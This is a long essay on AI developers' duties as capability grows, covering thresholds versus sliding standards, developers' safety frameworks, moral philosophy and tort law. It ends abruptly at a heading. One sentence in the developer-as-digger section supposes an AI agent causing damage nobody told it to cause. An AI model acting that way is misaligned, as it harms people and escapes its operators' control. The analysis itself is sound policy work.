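# Legal and Ethical Duties That Scale with Capability, and What AI Developers Owe

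## What it means for a duty to grow with capability

A capability-scaled duty becomes stricter as the duty-holder, or the thing it makes, becomes able to do more. Many legal rules work roughly this way. In the United States, the Federal Reserve supervises a bank more closely once its assets reach $250 billion. The European Union's Digital Services Act puts extra obligations on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. American workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, collected these examples to help legislators decide which AI developers a new law should cover.

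The central question is whether an AI developer's obligations should grow in the same way as its systems become more capable, and how anyone could write, measure and enforce such a duty. It is pressing in December 2026 because leading companies say they have reached thresholds they set for themselves. In September, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model meets the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. In November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, judging by what it expects of future models. Anthropic describes the policy containing that threshold as voluntary.

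### Three things called capability

People use "capability" to mean what an actor knows and can do, what its product can do, or how much harm could follow if something went wrong. These often rise together, so they are easy to treat as one quantity.

A hobbyist might keep two litres of concentrated nitric acid in a garage for etching metal, while a chemical plant might store two hundred tonnes of it. Litre for litre, the acid burns skin and gives off toxic fumes in the same way. A rule based only on these properties would treat both owners alike. But the plant has engineers, gas detectors and records of past leaks, while the hobbyist has a safety sheet and a pair of gloves. A ruptured tank could also endanger a neighbourhood, whereas a broken bottle would probably endanger one household.

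In that pair of cases, the plant's operators both know more and can do more harm than the hobbyist, so we don't have to decide which of the two justifies the stricter duty. We do have to decide when knowledge and the power to injure don't go together. Suppose the hobbyist is a retired process engineer who knows as much as anyone at the plant. Her expertise is a reason to expect better of her than of another amateur, but she can still do far less harm with two litres than the plant can with two hundred tonnes. Or suppose three untrained people buy the plant and run it themselves. The tank is just as dangerous as before. Few would accept their ignorance as a reason to ask less of them, and many would say they should not have the tank at all.

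Actual rules often combine these considerations. One American clean-air programme bases its permit requirement on both how much a facility could emit and what kind of facility it is. A chemical plant needs a permit if it could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, while the threshold for facilities outside the programme's listed categories is 250 tons.

The same separation appears in AI. A small organisation can build a very capable model, as Bommasani and colleagues observe of the Chinese company DeepSeek. A rule that sorted developers by head count would miss such an organisation and catch large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The harm a product could cause also does not depend only on its capability. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can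 use, has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos, which has looser protections. A malicious stranger with a Fable account can therefore do less harm than the underlying model would otherwise allow.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This is true only of a model that could help with such misuse. A model with no useful knowledge of pathogens needs no filter to keep it from sharing any. It seems more accurate to say that a model's capability limits how much help it can give, and that safeguards and access rules are the reason most users get less.

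### The curve and the staircase

The care a developer must take can rise with a system's capability along a smooth curve or in steps. A sliding standard has no fixed line, and the care it requires rises gradually with the circumstances. The ordinary duty of care, the general legal duty to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property, works roughly this way because what is reasonable depends on the danger. A threshold is a fixed line that triggers a defined set of extra duties once someone crosses it, so the care required stays level up to the line and then jumps.

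As an invented example, suppose capability is scored from 0 to 100. Under the curve, a developer owes one unit of care for each point. Under the staircase, it owes 10 units below a score of 50 and 60 units from 50 upward. Two models scoring 49 and 51 therefore require 49 and 51 units under the curve, but 10 and 60 under the staircase. Now suppose the test reads two points low. If a model's true score is 51, it is measured at 49, and its developer takes 2 units too little care under the curve and 50 too little under the staircase. If the true score is 30, the same error leaves the developer 2 units short under the curve but makes no difference under the staircase, where an error matters only if it moves the score across 50.

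In *Line Drawing in the Dark*, the legal scholar Adam Kolber (2021) calls the two sides of this contrast "smooth" and "bumpy". In a smooth relationship, a gradual change in the facts that matter legally produces a gradual change in the legal result. In a bumpy one, a small change sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. Most of his examples come from criminal law, where a misplaced line between manslaughter and murder can keep someone in prison for decades longer than necessary. He would smooth the law where doing so fits the best moral theory of the subject.

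A sliding standard makes it harder to predict what the law requires. Kolber points out that jurors who must decide whether someone acted "reasonably" have little data to go on. A developer planning a release therefore has to guess what they would conclude, such as how many weeks of testing are enough. Under negligence law alone, the developer may get an authoritative answer only after someone is hurt and sues. A regulator could give some guidance earlier. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose a flexible regulator for Britain that would oversee the most advanced AI development by applying principles.

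A threshold fits individual cases less closely. Bommasani and colleagues note that most risks vary continuously while thresholds set discrete boundaries, and that any threshold has to rely on something measurable even where nobody can fully measure the underlying risk. A developer just below the threshold owes none of the extra duties, however similar its model is to one just above, and it has a reason to stay below. The threshold also becomes outdated as the technology changes. Bommasani and colleagues still regard thresholds as necessary tools. Thresholds let a company know in advance which duties apply, and they let a regulator with few staff concentrate on a short list of firms. Criminal law has long had a similar tension. Eisenberg writes in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* that the law values both proportionality and predictability, yet is full of places where a tiny difference in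 conduct drastically changes the punishment.

Whether a rule is smooth or stepped is a separate question from whether it is precise or vague, and Kolber (2016) warns against confusing the two distinctions in a section heading of *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*. A law that made developers buy insurance in exact proportion to the size of their models would be smooth and precise. The line between manslaughter and murder, which in many American states depends on "extreme indifference to the value of human life", is stepped and vague. In negligence law, the care required rises smoothly with the danger, but the money owed jumps, because a defendant who was barely careful enough pays nothing and one who fell slightly short pays full compensation.

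Rule-writers can also add steps. OpenAI's policy has a "High" level of cyber capability below the "Critical" one. Google DeepMind's framework (2025) aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and in April 2026 the company added a further kind of capability level. With many small steps, a duty can grow almost continuously with capability, but each new step needs its own test and adds another boundary for people to argue over.

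### How developers train, test and release a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. The weights start out random. In the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text (a "token"), and a program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on tasks that people or software can score, such as writing code that must pass a test.

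Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for the first phase of training is six FLOP per weight per token. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, that gives 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as posing "systemic risk" by default. A since-rescinded US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

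A capability threshold, by contrast, describes something the system can do. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for chemical and biological weapons, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher CB-2 threshold covers models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

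To make such a judgement, a company runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. These range from benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, to long exercises with human experts. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model. One tested whether the model could carry out open-ended research and write a report on it.

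The developer then decides what the results mean. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's published test results, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the numbers go up and Anthropic decides whether they amount to a new threshold, though he thinks its decisions are mostly good. Self-assessment went worse under an earlier AI policy in New York. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies determined for themselves whether the policy covered them, and "widespread null compliance" followed.

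When a model crosses a threshold, its developer is normally obliged to add safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from the model. A company links capability thresholds to safeguards in a published policy called a safety framework. Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy. Some safeguards apply to public use, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring its use for signs of an attack. Others apply inside the company. For Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an evaluation of the model's behaviour that can block even internal use. Limiting access is also a safeguard, and OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers before anyone else.

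All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the weights. Most frontier developers do, running the model on computers they control while customers send it requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run, study or retrain the model, including to remove its refusals. The developer cannot monitor how people use the copies or recall them. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect, so the safeguards should include protection against theft.

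The order of these stages limits what a rule can do, because a rule's trigger must be knowable before the duty falls due. Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers into four kinds. Cost differs from the others in the table below because legislators have mostly used it as a proxy for capability or harm that they could not yet observe.

| What the rule counts | What it tries to capture | Example outside AI | When an AI developer knows the answer |
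|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff or revenue | What the actor can do | Ten-employee exemption for injury logs | Before training |
| Training compute or money spent | A stand-in for capability or harm | Tons of pollutant a plant could emit | Before training, as an estimate |
| Evaluation results | What the product can do | Laboratory limit on lead in children's products | After training |
| Users and types of use | How much harm could follow | 45 million monthly users of a platform | After release |

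A duty to screen training data, for instance, cannot sensibly depend on how many people use the model, because the developer learns that number only after training.

### The competing positions

Some scholars and lawyers would leave the matter to liability, under which a developer pays for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, and the care required rises with the danger without a fixed threshold. The companies' safety frameworks instead assume that measured capabilities should trigger specified safeguards. Supporters of legislation want statutes to set the thresholds, so that a company cannot move them when they become inconvenient. Others think graded duties on models are the wrong tool. The British government took a version of this view in 2022, holding that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself", as Ritchie and colleagues recount. Much of the disagreement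 is about facts. A capability threshold is of little use unless someone can measure the capability before the danger arrives, and grading duties by capability makes sense only if capability tracks danger reasonably well. A voluntary framework also depends on developers keeping a burdensome duty when their rivals do not.

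## The moral argument that greater power brings greater duty

Measuring capability is useful only if more capable developers should owe more. The usual argument is that people who can do more are responsible for more. Philosophers have defended versions that base this duty on the ability to help, another person's dependence on you, or your part in creating the danger. An AI developer's duties depend a good deal on which of these applies.

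### Arguments from the power to help

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that if someone has the power to make a change and can see that it will reduce injustice, that is a strong argument for making it. He calls this the obligation of effective power, and contrasts it with the social-contract tradition, in which people owe each other duties because everyone gains from cooperating. He cites the Buddha's teaching that humans have responsibilities to animals because humans are so much more powerful. Likewise, a mother has a reason to help her child because she can do things that the child cannot do for itself, whether or not she gets anything back. In a 2008 lecture with the same title, Sen argues that capability, by which he means what a person is actually able to do or be, is a kind of power, so it brings obligations as well as advantages.

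Sen argues that if a person can take an action and judges that it would make the world more just, she must seriously consider taking it. He does not claim that she must take it, because there may be many such actions and she cannot take them all. On this view, powerful people have more actions to consider, but it is unclear how much they have to do.

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) is far more demanding. Writing while refugees from East Bengal were dying for lack of food and shelter, Singer argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. His weaker version requires us to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, since muddy clothes matter very little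 next to a life. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether the child is ten yards or ten thousand miles away.

His principle is the same for everyone, but it gives the rich greater duties because they can prevent more bad things without sacrificing too much. A moral rule can therefore create duties that scale with capability even if it doesn't mention anyone's level of capability.

Robert Goodin's central claim in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), according to the commentary *The Vulnerability Principle*, is that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those people are specially vulnerable to our choices. A doctor owes a patient a great deal because the patient's health depends on the doctor's decisions. Goodin applies the idea well beyond people to whom we have promised something. This matters for AI because most of the people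 a misused model could hurt have never agreed to its developer's terms of service. Another commentary, *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, objects that many special duties also rest partly on what a person has volunteered to do. That objection hardly excuses an AI developer, since it chose to build the model.

### Capacity beside causation

The political philosopher David Miller treats capacity as one ground of responsibility among several. In "Distributing Responsibilities" (2001), he considers who should put a bad situation right. The capacity principle assigns the job according to how well each party could do it. Miller finds that this principle combines how effectively someone can act with how great a burden acting would be. The strongest swimmer on a beach might also be terrified of the water, which makes it less obvious that he should go in. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*,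 replies that a measure of capacity should not include this burden. If two people are equally likely to save a child, but the water will ruin one person's clothes, he thinks they have the same capacity and equally strong obligations.

Companies can differ in the same way. Two developers might be equally able to protect their models' weights from theft, even though the expense would be trivial for one and would bankrupt the other. By Ballivian's measure they have equal capacity, while Miller would consider the difference in cost before deciding.

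Miller lists three grounds for duty besides capacity: causal responsibility (your action led to the harm), moral responsibility (you were also at fault) and ties of community. A later book added responsibility for outcomes and benefit from the situation. Dzah lists all six in a thesis on Miller's theory. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory may leave states with no duty to remedy deprivation elsewhere that they caused and were to blame for. This risk would be greatest if capacity were the only ground, because a man who had pushed a child into the water could then leave the rescue to a better swimmer.

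In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), Iris Marion Young examined harms that no single person causes. Her example is the clothing industry, where a retailer may buy from thousands of suppliers and the factory owner at the bottom of the supply chain can truthfully say that competitors would undercut him if he paid more. Courts look for a particular wrongdoer whose act led to a particular harm. Young thought this approach was necessary but not enough, and argued that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it.

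In the 2006 version of the article, Young gave four grounds on which people's shared responsibility can differ. Power is how much influence someone has over the process, and privilege is how much they gain from it. Interest is how much they have at stake, so the garment workers themselves also bear some responsibility. Collective ability is how readily people can act together, for instance through a union. On this account, a leading AI company would have more responsibility than a small one to help change the competitive conditions in which both work, since it has more influence over them and probably gains more from them. Its customers, investors and government would also bear some responsibility.

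In his 1973 essay *Technology and Responsibility*, Hans Jonas argued that technology had changed the subject matter of ethics. Earlier moral thinkers could assume that human action had a short reach. Once people could damage the whole biosphere, in his view, they became responsible for it because they had power over it. Jonas wanted an ethics of long-range responsibility that extends as far as our power does, and he addressed it to public policy more than to private conduct. He also thought we needed a new kind of humility because our power to act had exceeded our power to foresee the results.

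### What "ought implies can" leaves open

Discussions of power and duty often appeal to the maxim "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. It means that a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it, so a man who cannot swim does nothing wrong by failing to swim out to a drowning child. The maxim does not imply that everyone who can do something must do it. Most adults could spend this evening painting a neighbour's fence, and hardly any of them are obliged to. Being able to act removes the excuse of inability, but the duty has to come from something else, such as a promise or a child in danger.

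Miller says much the same in a later article, *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. He writes that a bystander who can meet a victim's need always has some reason to act, but not yet a duty that others may enforce. He thinks physical closeness usually turns this reason into an enforceable duty. The victim often depends on the one person nearby, the two have met face to face, and the danger lies within a space over which the bystander claims some control. In such cases, Miller would let a non-swimmer push a reluctant strong swimmer to attempt the rescue by threatening to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. Singer gives closeness no moral weight, but he too requires more than ability. There must be something bad to prevent, and preventing it must require only a tolerable sacrifice.

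Inability does not always excuse a person from a duty. Miller notes that it would be wrong for someone to handcuff himself to a tree to avoid having to carry out a rescue, even though he then could not help. Being unable to do something safely is also no excuse for doing it dangerously, because a person can nearly always not do it at all. The three untrained people who bought a chemical plant may be unable to run it safely, but they can choose not to run it. A developer that lacks the skill to make a dangerous model safe is in the same position.

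### Two swimmers and a pond

Suppose a child is drowning in the middle of a deep pond and two strangers, Ruth and Owen, are standing on the bank. Ruth is a strong swimmer who could almost certainly save the child at little risk to herself. Owen can barely swim the width of a pool and would be more likely to drown than to succeed. Ruth ought to swim out. Owen ought not to, but he should still help in other ways, such as calling an ambulance and looking for a rope. So far, their duties differ only because their abilities do.

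Now suppose that Ruth dug the pond last week, next to a footpath, and left it unfenced. Her duty to swim out becomes stronger, and many people would expect her to take a bigger risk than a passing stranger. Barry (2005) describes a widely held "contribution principle", on which we are responsible for addressing severe deprivation to the extent that we helped cause it. But Ruth also had duties before the child arrived. She should have put up a fence, or at least a sign, and she was morally at fault from the day she left the pond open, even if no child had ever come along. American courts have long placed similar duties on landowners. Faraci and Jaworski (2014), in *To Inspect and Make Safe*, explain that under the traditional approach an owner must take reasonable care towards guests and customers, which often includes warning them of dangers, inspecting the land and making it safe.

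Suppose instead that Owen dug it. His poor swimming still excuses him from swimming out, but not from failing to build a fence. If anything, he had more reason to build one, since he knew he could not rescue anybody who fell in. The need for a fence depends on how deep the water is and how many children use the path, not on how well the owner swims.

A duty to help grows with the helper's ability, while a duty not to endanger others grows with the danger a person creates. Ability still matters to the second duty because it lets people create larger dangers. For example, someone with an excavator can dig a quarry that floods, which is more dangerous than a garden pond dug with a spade.

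An AI developer mostly resembles the digger. It makes the model, decides who may use it and chooses the safeguards, so its main duty is not to endanger people. The comparison is imperfect because many of the harms people fear from AI involve someone misusing a model, as if a third person had thrown the child into the pond. That person would bear most of the blame. But Young points out that finding hired thugs guilty of beating garment workers does not absolve the multinational companies that market the clothes. Likewise, a digger who had good reason to expect such an attack should have done something to prevent it. When an AI agent causes damage that nobody told it to cause, there may be no third person to blame.

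It may also be hard to tell how much a developer contributed to a harm. Barry argues that moral judgements in such cases need quite different standards of proof from those of criminal and even civil courts, where wrongly holding someone responsible is more serious. On that view, a developer might have to act on a suspicion too weak to persuade a jury.

Developers can also have duties to help. A company whose model is unusually good at finding software flaws could check the systems of hospitals it has never dealt with. It would be acting like Ruth the passer-by, and in many countries the law would not compel it to help. In *The Inefficiency of the No-Duty-to-Rescue Rule*, Grush calls the absence of a general duty to rescue one of the most settled rules of the common law. But if the company is about to release the model to the public, helping the hospitals looks more like fencing its own pond.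 A developer could accept the no-rescue rule entirely and still owe the public safeguards on what it has made.

### Fairness, ignorance and excessive demands

Ruth, the passer-by, might complain that because she trained for years, she has to swim in cold water while Owen waits with a towel. Part of the answer is that the swim is less of a burden for her than it would be for him. Miller accepts that a fair division of a rescue need not burden everyone equally, since some people have capacities that others lack. Compensation can also offset an unequal burden. Miller imagines a lifeguard who insists on finishing his sandwich while a bather drowns, and thinks that a bystander who goes in instead can demand compensation from the lifeguard. Where people often need rescuing, Miller would leave the job to paid professionals.

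The complaint is much weaker when Ruth the digger makes it. She chose to have a pond, and fencing it is part of having one. A frontier developer also chooses its business and earns money from it. It would have a fair complaint only if a rule burdened it for its competence rather than for the danger. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models, but one has the better safety team. A rule that demanded more of that company because it could do more would penalise it for hiring the team.

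A duty that grows with ability may also give people a reason to stay weak. If being able to swim means having to rescue people, some will choose not to learn. Miller's answer is only partial. He calls someone who deliberately avoids places where he might have to rescue anyone "something of a moral louse", but does not think such a person breaches a duty. Miller allows that we may owe it to others not to disable ourselves, and perhaps to learn basic skills such as first aid.

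The same incentive can be useful when the duty is not to endanger others. Someone who digs a shallower pond to avoid needing a fence has made a drowning less likely. A developer that keeps detailed knowledge of pathogens out of a model, even if only to stay below a threshold, has likewise removed some of the danger.

Staying ignorant of a danger is worse than learning about it, because the danger exists either way. The introduction to one edition of *Technology and Responsibility* draws from Jonas's argument a duty to seek knowledge adequate to the causal power of our actions, so people who act on a larger scale have to find out more. On Young's account of ordinary blame, ignorance reduces a person's responsibility only if it is excusable. A developer that skips a test for fear of what it might find has no such excuse, so a capability-scaled duty should depend on what the developer ought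 to have known as well as on what it knew.

Philosophers disagree about where such duties end. Singer concludes from his principle that, as things are, we ought to be working full time to relieve great suffering. On the stronger version of the principle, we should keep giving until giving more would cause us and our dependents as much suffering as it would prevent. Many readers take this as proof that the argument is flawed. Singer replies that the conclusion is a criticism of our ordinary standards, and that what people think they can do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. Miller avoids the conclusion by limiting the strict duty of rescue, in normal cases, to victims close by, whom few of us ever meet.

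A duty not to endanger has a more natural limit, because a person can usually satisfy it by stopping. Ruth, for example, can fill in the pond. Stopping also means losing benefits, and with AI much of that loss may fall on other people, such as patients who would have benefited from a drug the model helped to discover. Any judgement about how much care is reasonable should account for these losses, but they do not give a developer a general right to release a dangerous model whenever the safeguards are expensive.

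### When others do less than their share

Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that when several people could help and most of them do nothing, those who do their part need not make up for those who don't. He sees helping others as a shared project in which each person owes at most what she would owe if everyone did their part.

Singer put the cost of keeping the Bengali refugees alive for a year at £464 million, which 92.8 million people could cover by giving £5 each. Suppose only 10 million people give £5, raising £50 million. If £5 was a fair share, Murphy would say that each of them has done enough. Singer would say that they have to keep giving, and a total of £46.40 each would cover the whole cost. He had already considered and rejected the argument for stopping at £5 in 1972. He wrote that it shows a person need give no more than £5 if everyone else gives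 £5, and that this has no bearing on a world in which they do not.

Miller takes a position between the two. He imagines five bystanders and five drowning people, so that each bystander's fair share is one rescue. Four of the bystanders walk away. The fifth has a duty of justice to save one person, and others may force him to do it. After that, he has a very strong reason to save the other four if the burden is not excessive, and he may have a humanitarian duty to do so. But nobody may force him, and if he refuses, the four who left, rather than he, have wronged the victims.

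Critics of this kind of view consider it from the victims' position. According to Miller, Michael Ridge argues that someone must bear the burden when people fail to comply, and that the remaining rescuers and the victims should divide it fairly. If the fifth bystander stops after one rescue, the victims bear the whole burden. Anya Karnein also defends a duty to take up the slack. The critics seem right at least when further rescues take little effort, since the unfairness of an extra swim is small compared with four deaths. It is harder to say what a person owes when each rescue is burdensome and many people fail to do their share. States face a similar difficulty over climate change, where richer countries have accepted heavier duties and do not always meet them.

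Murphy's limit applies to duties to help, so it does not reduce anyone's duty not to endanger others. If four neighbours leave their ponds unfenced, the fifth has just as much reason to fence hers, and the fence costs her the same as it would have anyway. The fair-share view therefore does not support a developer that cites careless rivals as a reason to drop its own safeguards. The developer would need a different argument, for instance that its safeguards no longer make anyone safer. Murphy's view would support a developer that objected to making up for its rivals' failures, for instance by paying to defend hospitals against attacks carried out with another company's model.

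## How law outside AI ties duties to capability

The ordinary duty of care rises with the danger a person creates, and American lawyers often explain how with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In that case, Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, had to decide who should pay for the sinking of a barge, the *Anna C*.

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside it. Men from a tug adjusted its ropes badly, and all six barges drifted away. A tanker's propeller then broke a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The bargee who looked after it had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

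Hand wrote that an owner's duty in such cases depends on the probability that the vessel will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L. A storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, so the owner has to do more. The bargee need not always be aboard, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". But the court held that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

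### Putting numbers into the Hand formula

Hand used no figures, but suppose a tank of acid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of rupturing in any year. Its owner can pay $500 a year for an alarm, $40,000 for a second wall or $80,000 for a night crew, and each halves the remaining risk. The alarm reduces the yearly probability from 0.001 to 0.0005, the wall then reduces it to 0.00025, and the crew to 0.000125. The owner has a duty to take each precaution that costs less than the drop in probability it brings multiplied by the loss.

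| Loss if the tank ruptures | Expected yearly saving from the alarm ($500) | From the wall ($40,000) | From the crew ($80,000) | Spending the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1,000 | $500 | $250 | $500 |
| $200 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $40,500 |
| $2 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | $120,500 |

The chance of a rupture is the same in every row. Only the possible loss changes, perhaps because a town has grown up around the plant. The owner has to spend more as the possible loss rises, but not in proportion. A loss a thousand times greater requires 241 times the spending, because the owner takes the cheapest precautions first and each later one removes less risk.

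The formula is only as reliable as the estimate of P. Hand could review more than a dozen earlier decisions about unattended vessels, going back to 1843, and harbour workers knew roughly how often barges broke loose. A court facing a new kind of accident has no such record. If the possible loss is $2 billion, misjudging the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points changes the expected annual loss by $2 million.

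The formula leaves out the owner's wealth. B is the cost of the wall, which is the same for a struggling firm as for a rich one. Courts have relaxed this for dangers that the defendant did not create. In 1961, lightning set fire to a tall gum tree on a farm in Western Australia. The farmer felled the tree and left it to burn itself out, and wind later carried the fire onto his neighbours' land. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1966), the Privy Council in London, which then heard final appeals from Australia, held him liable. But it also held that when a hazard arises by itself, the law should expect less of an occupier who is infirm or has little money than of one who can easily deal with it. This is close to the difference between Ruth the passer-by and Ruth the digger, because a person's means affect how much she must do about a danger she finds but are a much weaker excuse when she created it.

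### Superior skill

Negligence law compares a defendant with an imaginary reasonable person, whose abilities set a minimum. A learner driver who does his best is still negligent if he drives worse than a competent driver would. People with knowledge, perception or judgment above that minimum must use it to recognise risks, under section 289 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a 1965 summary of American case law that state courts often follow. Section 12 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, treats above-average skill or knowledge as one of the circumstances for a jury to consider.

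In *Cervelli v. Graves* (1983), a cement truck collided with a pickup that was sliding on black ice. The truck's driver had more than ten years' experience and had taken a defensive driving course. The trial judge told the jurors that the reasonable person is not "the exceptionally skillful one", and they found the driver not at fault. The Wyoming Supreme Court reversed because the jurors should have been free to consider his skill. It quoted an old statement that the vigilance required of a person varies with the probable consequences of carelessness and with that person's "command of means to avoid injuring others".

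The injured man had argued that truck drivers owed a higher standard of care as a matter of law because they held a higher class of licence. Wyoming licensed drivers by class, with a dividing line at a vehicle weight of 16,000 pounds. The court disagreed because the classes determined which vehicles a person could drive, and every driver owed due care in the circumstances. The law thus used a threshold to decide who could drive the truck and a sliding standard to judge how they drove it.

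In *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered a crash in which a 65-foot truck hit a car turning left in the rain. An expert told the jury that truck drivers should reduce their speed by a third on wet roads and that a truck with an empty trailer takes longer to stop. The jury put 65 per cent of the blame on the trucker, who had been driving such vehicles for 31 years. He complained that the judge had held him to a heightened standard by comparing him with a reasonable truck driver. The Supreme Court replied that a person with special knowledge meets the standard of ordinary care by using that knowledge.

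*A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin*, Hackett's guide for defence lawyers, argues that the rule seems to raise the standard whatever courts call it. He seems right about the practical effect, since a jury that has heard about the one-third reduction may blame a trucker for a speed it would forgive in a tourist. Hackett also reports that the court's chief justice agreed with the result but would have limited the rule to settings such as medicine, where everyone doing the work needs special skills. She thought the same standard should apply to everyone on a public road.

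The rule does put experts at a slight disadvantage, as a company with a good safety team might complain, but only because they can't claim they didn't know about the risk. Slowing down on a wet road is no harder for an experienced trucker than for anyone else.

### New devices and old customs

A duty can also grow because someone else invents something. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Four other tows had sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater after at least some of their masters received a weather report. The owner of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had not supplied radios, and the crews' private sets were out of order. Only one company on that coast equipped its tugs with radios.

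Hand held the tugs' owner liable in a 1932 opinion, which Whitney reproduces in part in *The T.J. Hooper*. He reasoned that an adequate radio set was cheap and fairly reliable, and that an owner could not rely on what others did, since a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He didn't strictly need to go beyond custom, because by his own account the trade had no settled custom about radios. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues nevertheless read the case in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) as establishing that custom cannot override reasonable practice, and they apply the point to voluntary AI standards.

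The tugs were no more dangerous in 1928 than they had been ten years before, but a useful precaution had become cheap, which lowered B, the burden of precaution in the Hand formula. The law can therefore require more care as an industry becomes better able to prevent harm, even if its ability to cause harm stays the same.

### Activities that stay dangerous despite care

For a few activities, taking care is not a defence. Someone who blasts rock with explosives normally has to pay for the damage, however careful they were. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third), this strict liability applies to an activity that creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, unless the activity is "one of common usage".

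Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives two reasons why strict liability reduces accidents more than negligence does. First, it encourages precautions that a court could not easily check. A construction firm might replace an ageing crane if it had to pay for any accident, but keep it if a victim first had to prove that the firm needed a newer one. Second, strict liability affects whether people carry on the activity. Even with the alarm and the wall, the acid tank in the middle row of the table has expected accident losses of $50,000 a year. Suppose it earns its owner $30,000 a year after the cost of those precautions. Under negligence, the owner has taken enough care, pays nothing for accidents and keeps the tank. Under strict liability, the owner expects to lose $20,000 a year and gets rid of the tank.

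Shavell criticises the second condition, which exempts driving, hunting and boating from strict liability because so many people do them. American courts have also classed transporting hazardous substances, spraying pesticides and operating a dam as common. If one person in a town does something dangerous enough to justify strict liability and a hundred neighbours take it up, the case for making each of them pay is just as strong, but the rule now exempts them all. That is hard to defend if the purpose is to prevent accidents. Shavell finds no other country with this condition. English law, which developed from a Victorian case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's coal mine, relies mainly on whether the use of land creates an unusually high risk. He traces the American condition to the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938, and thinks they may have wanted a convenient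 way to limit strict liability.

The first condition also excludes many activities. ELR's *Indiana Harbor Belt R.R. v. American Cyanamid Co* records a 1990 federal appeals court ruling that a manufacturer sending acrylonitrile, a highly toxic chemical, by rail through a populated area was not strictly liable. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling would have prevented the leak, so negligence law could deal with it. Strict liability required that the activity remain dangerous even after everyone involved had done their job properly, not just that the substance be dangerous.

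### What states owe

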